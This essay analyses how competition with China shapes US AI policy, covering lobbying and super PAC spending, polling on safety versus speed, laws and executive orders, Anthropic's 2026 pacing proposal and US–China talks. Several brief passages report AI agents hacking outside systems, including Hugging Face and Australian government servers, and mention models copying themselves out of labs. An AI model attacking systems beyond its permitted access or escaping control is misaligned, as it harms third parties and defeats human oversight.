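Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the split between OpenAI and Anthropic. Their businesses are very similar, but in 2025 OpenAI supported a federal law overriding state AI laws and Anthropic lobbied against one, according to a comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. The two later moved closer, and in May 2026, Axios reported, both backed the Illinois bill, which would require safety reports. OpenAI's Lehane said that similar laws in several big states would in effect create a national standard. Large laboratories already write such reports,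 so the bill would add little work for them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also drawn opposite lessons from DeepSeek. In March 2025 OpenAI cited DeepSeek when it asked for relief from state rules. Anthropic told the White House that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons, even plainly malicious ones, and that the government therefore needed to be able to test models quickly (Platformer).

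### Requests older than DeepSeek

A rough way to test whether DeepSeek changed anyone's mind is to check what the companies wanted before R1 came out in January 2025.

| Request | Older than R1? |
|---|---|
| Lighter regulation (OpenAI, Google, Meta) | Yes. All three lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act by 2023 and opposed a California safety bill in 2024 |
| Fair use for training (OpenAI) | Yes. It used this defence after The New York Times sued it in December 2023 |
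| No limits on open models (Meta) | Yes. Zuckerberg's essay appeared in July 2024 |
| Selling chips to China (Nvidia) | Yes. It designed weaker chips for China after the 2022 controls |
| Tighter chip controls (Anthropic) | Yes, by two weeks |
| Action against distillation (OpenAI, Anthropic) | No |
| Keeping Chinese models out of trusted data centres (OpenAI) | No |
| Pacing (Anthropic) | No, but Amodei's main reason was the danger from AI itself |

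DeepSeek therefore didn't lead the companies to want most of these policies, though it could have given them a better reason to want them. By the end of January, supporters of chip controls had more evidence than at the start of the month that Chinese laboratories were close behind.

The argument is also older than chatbots. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traces it through earlier disputes over antitrust and privacy law. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, responded to worries about the size of American technology companies by saying that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that several competition bills in the House would endanger national security, partly because their limits on mergers wouldn't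 apply to foreign rivals. Former senior defence officials then made similar points in a letter. Politico found that all 12 signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

On privacy, Zuckerberg warned that requiring people's consent for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in arguing against a federal privacy bill. AI Now replies that China was writing data protection laws and enforcing antitrust rules more strictly against Alibaba and Tencent, so its companies weren't as free as the lobbyists implied. Neither the competition bills nor the privacy bill became law, but they had other opponents, including Californian politicians who feared that the privacy bill would weaken their state's law. President Biden rejected the argument in a 2021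 executive order, which called for more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies.

A company's claim can be true even when the company stands to gain from it. Microsoft was right that Chinese companies were renting chips abroad, even though the rules it wanted would have brought it customers. But a motive reduces how much a listener can learn from the company's word. If Nvidia would call export controls a failure whether or not they were failing, its saying so is no evidence either way. Motives therefore matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as Anthropic's count of distillation attempts, and hardly matter for checkable claims, such as the Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market.

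### Lobbying and campaign money

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. In 2025 Amazon spent $17.9 million, Alphabet $13.1 million and Microsoft $9.4 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia spent $4.9 million, seven times as much as in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts Washington lobbyists' income from AI-related work that year at almost $130 million, a record. *The AI Industry Boom* (2026), also from Bloomberg Government, reports that preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, was a dominant subject.

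Anthropic and OpenAI spend less on lobbying than Meta, but their spending is growing faster. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026), but its third-quarter spending rose only slightly in a year, from $5.8 million (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*) to $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

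POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. POGO's totals are higher than the quarterly figures above, so the two series can't be combined.

The filings list the subjects lobbyists raised but not the arguments they made. In the second quarter, Anthropic lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta and Amazon also lobby on taxes, trade and privacy. These filings can't be used to work out how much the companies spent on warnings about China.

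Companies and executives spent far more on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms. The money went to nonprofits that can hide their donors and to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Meta also set aside $65 million to help elect friendly state officials.

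The two main networks disagree about regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. It had raised more than $140 million by April 2026 (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)), including money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and had raised over $80 million by June (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

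The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and wanted AI rules.

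Super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts that spending at almost $4.1 million, while Stan puts it at $4.8 million. Most of the $250 million in White's title is cryptocurrency money. In Colorado, a Democrat whom Public First had helped by attacking his opponent won a seat. But in October even Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

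Some of this money paid for warnings about China. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement by Leading the Future's Republican arm that praised a candidate for supporting technology investment to "defeat China". The advertisement never mentioned AI, presumably because the strategists thought opposition to China would appeal to Republican primary voters more than support for AI.

Meta spent over $85 million on the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to a critical opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft. In spring 2026 the group's chief executive wrote that Beijing was trying to talk Americans "into handcuffing ourselves", as Capelouto reported. Capelouto also cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.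 Viewers may not know who paid for an influencer's video, in which case they can't allow for the sponsor's motive as they can with a company's own advertisement. Build American AI, a nonprofit allied with Leading the Future, doesn't have to name its donors, according to NOTUS.

### What Americans choose when they can't have both

Most Americans say US leadership in AI is important when pollsters ask only about that. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 people rated the importance of leading at 6 out of 10 or higher. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too important or not at all important.

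Neither survey asked what people would give up to lead, but several others did. Time reported a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, and Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* covers one from March 2025. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll. Only the Fox News poll and a second Change Research poll, described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, clearly named China in the choice they offered.

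| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A careful approach, or being first | 75% of each party chose careful |
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Strict rules even if they slow innovation, or fewer rules for competitiveness even if riskier | 62% to 20% for strict rules |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | US adults | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for keeping rules |
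| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for careful |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or not | A majority for stricter rules |

Gallup also asked respondents whether it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 79 per cent said yes. Since 80 per cent wanted to keep the rules, at least 59 per cent held both views. Most people who want both choose the rules when they have to pick. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. AI Now lists that organisation among those that promote describing AI development as a race, so a sponsor's bias towards regulation is unlikely to explain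 the support for rules.

Mentioning China may slightly increase public support for developing AI quickly. About 20 per cent of respondents chose speed in the Fox News poll, which mentioned China, compared with 9 per cent in Gallup's, which didn't. But 11 per cent of Gallup's respondents were unsure, and the questions differed in other ways.

The polls share the weakness that "careful" and "safe" are attractive words. The pollsters also didn't tell respondents how far ahead China might get or what it might do with the lead. A voter who accepts being a few months behind might not accept Chinese dominance. Many voters may also think the United States is not ahead now. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, although model tests show the United States ahead.

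Voters' views on particular policies don't match any one company's. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute online poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found that 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported controls on AI exports to adversaries. Only 16 per cent of all respondents would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress does.

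The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a June 2018 experiment that tested the effect of race framing by giving randomly chosen groups different messages and then asking them all the same questions. Every respondent first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, which urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, warned that a race could end in catastrophe, or stressed what people in both countries have in common.

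People who read the warning agreed more with cooperating with China than with investing in military AI. In the other groups, including the one that read the nationalist article, people agreed about equally with both. This suggests that many people see no conflict between racing and cooperating until someone explains it. But even the comparison group read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show how people respond when nobody mentions one. It also predates ChatGPT by four years, and the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) called its survey findings more suggestive than conclusive.

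A more recent experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered seven countries. It varied whether AI rules aimed at safety or innovation, but not whether people read about an AI race. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. This is some evidence that Americans aren't the only people who want to restrain AI, though Chinese citizens' opinions don't decide Chinese policy.

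### What the argument won and lost

| Decision | Use of the China argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Secondary | The governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Secondary | Became law |
| Federal preemption | Central | The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025, and Trump then issued an executive order against state laws |
| Copyright | Central for OpenAI | No new exemption in the AI Action Plan |
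| Chip exports | Central for both sides | Looser in 2025, tighter in 2026 |
| A "Manhattan Project" for AGI | Central | Congress didn't create one |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic misuse and be able to shut the models down. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes and then wrote that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI argued that the bill could endanger national security by driving research abroad, but Responsible Statecraft notes that opponents widely used ordinary economic arguments. Governor Gavin Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered models based on their size, regardless of how risky their use was, so there is little reason to credit the veto to the China argument.

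A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It is a lighter law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. R1 had come out since the veto, so the Chinese threat looked bigger by the time he signed. The lighter burden on developers explains the different outcome better than anything China did.

Preemption was a harder test of the China argument, because its supporters put China at the centre of their case. Swartz notes that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have all warned that regulation could make America lose its lead. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That vote is a strong counterexample to a claim that Samm Sacks, the scholar who doubted that China was driving opposition to data centres, made to Transformer, that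 in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and described a race with adversaries for supremacy. The argument about China probably helped bring about the order, though Trump already disliked regulation. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Leading the Future was still asking for a national law after the midterms.

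Trump accepted the argument on copyright, but the law didn't change. When he presented the AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article their models learn from, and that China wasn't doing so. OpenAI had made a similar argument to the White House in March. But the plan contained no copyright exemption, and the judges who had sided with Anthropic and Meta a month earlier had applied the ordinary tests for fair use.

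The loosening of chip controls is the clearest case of officials repeating a company's argument. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology, a blunter version of the argument made by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In December, Trump also allowed sales of the more powerful H200.

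Nvidia's argument wasn't the only possible cause of the reversal. The US government was also bargaining with China over rare earths, which American factories need, and wanted a share of the revenue from the chips. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents the reversal as one of the rewards big spenders received. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose by about $4 million that year, but this timing is weak evidence that the money caused the reversal. Huang's personal access to Trump may have mattered more.

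In 2026 the argument for tighter chip controls won more support, and the November rule on rented chips included part of what Anthropic had asked for in May. Members of Congress and the USCC had also been pressing for tighter controls, so the rule can't be credited to Anthropic alone. Within 18 months, officials had cited competition with China as a reason both to sell it chips and to withhold them. Fear of China was present throughout, so it can't explain the change by itself.

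In November 2024, the commission's first recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission has no AI products to sell, so race framing doesn't come only from companies. Congress never set up the programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose is to use government data and computers for scientific research, not to win a race to AGI. The Manhattan Project cost more than $30 billion in today's money, and four American companies planned to spend about 20 times that in 2026 alone, so Congress may have seen little need to pay for such a race.

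## Whether competition with China should be the main frame for AI policy

Nearly everyone in the American debate thinks China is relevant to AI policy, but they disagree about what officials should ask first when someone proposes a new rule. If competition with China is the main frame, officials first ask how the rule would affect the American lead. Otherwise, they can start with the harm the rule would prevent and treat any loss of lead as one of its drawbacks.

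### Arguments for the frame

The most serious argument for this frame is that authoritarian control of powerful AI might never end. Arthur Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that the CCP wants to replace liberal societies with a "totalitarian template". Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. A ruler whose AI did most of the watching and some of the fighting would need fewer such people. Americans, by contrast, can at least vote out a government that misuses AI.

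But they can do so only as long as AI hasn't given their own government, or a company, the same means of control. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has conceded that surveillance is a huge danger but said that Americans would have far fewer rights if their country lost its lead. The remark appears in the Guardian's *China bogeyman looms large over American firms’ AI doomsday scenario* (2026), according to a summary by the Chinese news site Guancha, which mixed in praise for Beijing's approach. Karp sells such software to governments, so he has an interest in presenting the loss of that lead as the greater danger. The fear of permanent dictatorship is also a better reason to stop China from getting far ahead than to seek American supremacy, because neither country can impose its system on the other if their AI stays about equal.

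Amodei argues that a lead would give the US time for safety work and strengthen its position in talks. This works only if the US is willing to slow down at some point, and a government that treats every lost month as a defeat will never do so, however long its lead.

Rivalry also prompts governments to act when other concerns don't. Within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik in October 1957, Congress had created NASA and put large sums into science education. Fear of AI accidents has had much less effect. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive even after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and thought Congress was unlikely to pass significant safety laws before a major incident.

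Rivalry usually leads governments to spend money and remove obstacles, and much less often to add safeguards. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage. The main exception is security, since measures that stop Chinese spies from stealing a model also stop criminals and make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the laboratory. Fear of China could therefore lead Congress to fund some safety work that it otherwise wouldn't.

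### Arguments against it

Critics say that framing AI policy around competition with China helps to create that competition. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal wrote that both countries "are driven as much by fear as by hope of progress" (quoted in Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China*). Chinese leaders believed that falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short their country's return to power. American efforts to stay ahead confirm that belief, and the Chinese response then alarms Americans. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report that raised the option of bombing Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. Such a report gives Chinese planners who read it another reason to hurry and to hide the data centres.

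Beijing's ambitions are older than most of this talk of a race, though. In 2014 it adopted a plan to lead in chips by 2030, and in 2017 it adopted one to lead in AI by the same year. According to *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026), leading Chinese companies now want to overtake the United States whatever it takes, and their developers dismiss American alarm as hypocrisy. These companies would carry on even if American politicians stopped talking about a race. But Washington can affect how hostile the competition becomes, which matters if hostility makes developers less careful.

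A second complaint is that the frame makes every domestic rule look like a concession to Beijing. Chinese companies have rules of their own, which weakens the case for seeing American rules that way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* finds that Chinese officials are more concerned about governing AI than American politicians are. Many Chinese rules concern political content, and Americans wouldn't want to copy them, but complying with them still takes companies time and money.

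Supporters of the frame can fairly reply that some rules would slow American laboratories, but the delay varies widely from rule to rule. The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Lifland modelled would delay automated AI research by about two months, while a rule against chatbots flirting with children would not delay frontier research. Effects on competition with China are therefore a reasonable test for rules about frontier training, but not for most other rules.

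The frame can also distract officials from dangers that would benefit no country. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, made this point in the Guardian article. In Guancha's version, Thibaut said that building killer robots first wouldn't count as winning, because nobody wants them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world neglected a real military scare between the two countries because it was busy imagining other disasters. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) also warns of concentrated power at home, and argues that the industry invokes China to protect itself from a bipartisan backlash.

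A Chinese lead could plausibly make accidents more likely, because Chinese laboratories have published so little safety work. But being ahead of China didn't prevent incidents at American companies, which account for the best-documented cases of AI agents attacking outside systems. Amodei wrote that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese companies may have had similar incidents and not disclosed them.

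Rivalry also makes cooperation harder. Experts quoted by the Guardian objected that Anthropic, by campaigning for safety and chip controls together, had tied AI safety to an economic contest that governments could discuss separately. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam. Li Yuhua notes in an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu that Amodei compares a limit on AI progress to those arms talks.

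The comparison suggests that rivals can reach an agreement, but it gives less reason to think they can verify compliance. Satellites could count missile silos, but while they can locate a large data centre, they can't show whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' queries. The United States and the Soviet Union were also roughly equal in 1972, whereas the US government now wants an agreement that keeps the country ahead.

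The last objection is that people who see AI as a race focus on the best models, when the use of ordinary ones may matter more. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could gain in the long run if American AI investment collapses, because China puts more weight on practical uses than on breakthroughs. This objection is about how people measure who is ahead, and a government that accepts it could still compete with China over adoption. If recursive self-improvement is strong, however, focusing on the best models is right.

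### September 2026: two refusals on grounds of China

The dispute over pacing tested these arguments in practice. Mok's (2026) account, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, begins on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post that had 172 million views, Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

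Amodei published his call for pacing four days later. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported stricter safety standards. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that companies could coordinate without giving up the American lead.

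Trump rejected the idea the next day. He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way (Reuters, cited in Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Within days he was calling the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). European governments didn't want to halt AI either.

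House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an AI moratorium on CNN, saying, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). He wanted company leaders to meet with lawmakers and work out the right balance. He didn't expect Congress to go first, according to Phifer (2026) in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*.

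Johnson rejected a moratorium that Amodei hadn't requested. Even if Amodei had requested one, its effect would depend on its length. If the American lead is seven months and Chinese laboratories keep working at their usual pace, a three-month halt would leave a lead of four months, while a one-year halt would put China five months ahead. Johnson didn't mention the length of the halt or the size of the lead.

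*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published in the British magazine UnHerd, made a fuller case. Leavy sees two ways to win, either supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or reaching superintelligence first, and argues that Amodei's plan threatens both. The plan requires outside inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which rules out open weights.

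Leavy is right that open-weight models fit badly with such rules. But the rules would apply to the most capable models, and most of the open-weight models people download are much weaker. Leavy also assumes that whoever reaches superintelligence first can control it. Amodei called for a slowdown because he doubts that companies are ready to control it, and Leavy replies that slowing down is no way to win.

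The Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", though China might have welcomed it if it were a gift. This doesn't prove Trump and Leavy wrong, because the essay made two requests that would affect China in opposite ways. Amodei asked for a slowdown, which might help Chinese laboratories catch up, but he also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to ...", which would hold them back (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Trump reacted to the first request and Beijing to the second. Whether the whole package favours China depends on which effect is bigger. Neither government offered an estimate, although Parrack later calculated that the United States had room to slow down somewhat.

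The White House did accept some safeguards. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord there on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Fear of China therefore didn't block every safety measure, but those that survived wouldn't obviously slow anyone down.

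### Talks between Trump and Xi

Xi made a state visit to Washington in the week before the accord. On the second day of the visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert argued in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that this made the need for guard rails especially clear. The two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei (2026) applauded the agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

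Trump nevertheless turned down calls to work with China on AI safety soon afterwards, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October. The two decisions are compatible because a hotline lets one government tell the other that a runaway system isn't an attack, but doesn't limit what either country builds.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. So by December the two countries had a way to talk in an emergency and some shared phrases,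 but no agreed limit on AI development.

### How a deal might work

Lifland thinks such a limit is probably necessary because safety work will take longer than the American lead allows. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the CCP seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, and try to slow China down as well.

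China could use the pause to catch up while pretending to negotiate. The plan lets the United States end the pause at any time, but American officials would have to notice, while they still had a lead, that China was stalling. With a lead of about seven months, a long negotiation is impossible unless Chinese laboratories slow down too.

Beijing also has little reason to accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from this problem and proposes that Washington "trade throttling for pacing". The United States would threaten to throttle China's AI development, so that Beijing would have something to gain by agreeing that both countries should slow down.

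The most obvious way to slow China's AI development is to cut its supply of computing power. Amodei's plan combines talks with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls", and the two are in tension. Washington can't offer to relax the controls in return for restraint if it will keep them whatever Beijing does. But it also can't take back chips it has sold to China as part of a deal if China later breaks the deal.

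Rented chips would avoid some of this problem, because a data centre outside China can cut off a customer at once. The Commerce Department restricted such rentals in November 2026, which gave Washington something it could later offer to restore, although nobody presented the rule that way. Chinese laboratories could still save the models they had trained before losing access. A threat to restrict access may also convince Beijing that it needs its own chips sooner.

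Chinese commentators already suspect that a joint slowdown would be a trap. Li compares it to a famous banquet in Chinese history at which the host planned to have a guest killed. If an agreement relied on model tests, monitoring of compute and outside inspectors, American industry standards might become the international ones and limit China's chance to catch up. For Beijing to sign, an agreement would probably need tests designed by both countries and some assurance that the slower pace wouldn't keep China behind.

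### The steps of 30 November

American companies acted without waiting for a deal. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

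*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead. But Anthropic's other research continued, so the AI Futures Project estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by only days. The American lead should shrink by a similarly small amount, and the gain in safety should also be small unless Anthropic uses the time unusually well.

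Amodei also proposed a law covering risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and the pacing of frontier development. He still opposed a pause, writing, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

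A ceiling would affect the contest with China differently from a speed limit. If both countries progress at half speed, a seven-month gap becomes 14 months, though the difference in ability stays the same. If only American companies stop at a ceiling, Chinese companies can keep going until they reach it and the gap disappears. OpenAI's limits would rise as safeguards improved, so the wait might be short. But if a company can't show for two years that it is safe to continue, it will have to choose between keeping its promise and keeping its lead over China. Amodei's version is easier to reconcile with competition because he would slow down only as much as the American lead allows, but it offers weaker protection if two more years turn out to be necessary.

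### What the two sides disagree about

Trump and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China, and they reached opposite conclusions about slowing down. The frame alone therefore doesn't decide the question. Their disagreement, and Lifland's with both of them, is easier to see in a rough formula. Slowing down is the better choice if

(fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe) × (harm of a catastrophe) > (rise in the chance of Chinese dominance) × (harm of Chinese dominance)

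Suppose that slowing down would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 6, and raise the chance of Chinese dominance from 5 per cent to 10. The chance of catastrophe falls by four percentage points and the chance of dominance rises by five, so slowing down is better if Chinese dominance would be less than 0.8 times as bad as the catastrophe. The table shows the effect of changing one belief at a time. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

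| Changed belief | Fall in chance of catastrophe | Rise in chance of Chinese dominance | Slow down if dominance is less than this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 points | 5 points | 0.8 |
| AI is a tenth as dangerous | 0.4 points | 5 points | 0.08 |
| The American lead is longer | 4 points | 2 points | 2 |
| China would keep an agreement to slow down | 4 points | 1 point | 4 |
| Safety work needs many more years | 0.5 points | 5 points | 0.1 |

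Trump's public position fits the second row. If the warnings are exaggerated, even a small risk of losing to China outweighs the benefit of slowing down. His supporters don't need to show that the US lead is short, because they see little benefit in giving up any of it.

Amodei thinks AI is dangerous but that companies can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that an extra year or two could help a great deal. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei considers the size of the US lead over China crucial because it determines how much of that time the United States can take by itself.

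Lifland roughly agrees with Amodei about how long the lead is, but the AI Futures Project expects safety work to take far longer, as the last row shows. A slowdown by one country would therefore bring some risk from China and little safety. An agreement would allow more time for safety work and reduce the chance that China overtakes. For Lifland, the case for slowing down therefore depends almost entirely on whether China would sign an agreement and keep it. There is little evidence about that because no government has yet offered China one.

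A Chinese laboratory that overtook American ones by being careless might lose control of its AI and so fail to give China dominance. The formula omits this possibility because it treats a catastrophe and Chinese dominance as separate outcomes. For people who think AI is very dangerous, the possibility makes an agreement more valuable and racing less so.

### Treating China as one consideration among several

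Some people don't fit on either side. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs a group called Humans First, told Fox News that she wanted guardrails to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race". Many voters presumably want both too. Most rules allow for both, since protecting children, for example, barely reduces the US lead. But the two goals conflict over how fast to develop AI, and Kremer didn't say which should give way when they do.

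Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official whom OpenAI hired to work on strategy, rejects Amodei's focus on China but is also pessimistic about cooperating with Beijing, according to Guancha's summary of the Guardian article. These views are consistent, since someone can doubt that China would keep a promise without thinking that every American rule should depend on China.

Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, argues in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) that the United States and China should make safety a shared priority instead of racing for dominance. Hyams sits on the board of a super PAC that supports AI guardrails, and so is not a neutral party in the domestic debate over AI policy. Under the proposal, American safety policy would need China as a partner, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest chip controls but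 fits well with the hotline.

An official could consider competition with China only where it is likely to change the decision. For chip exports and the security of model weights, China is the main reason to have a policy. For tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, China matters in a narrower way, because an American rule does little good if an untested Chinese model with the same abilities is free to download. For fraud, children's safety or the use of AI by American police, China hardly matters. Limits on frontier training are harder to judge, because the official has to estimate both how dangerous the models would be and how large the American lead is, and a mistake about either could do serious harm.
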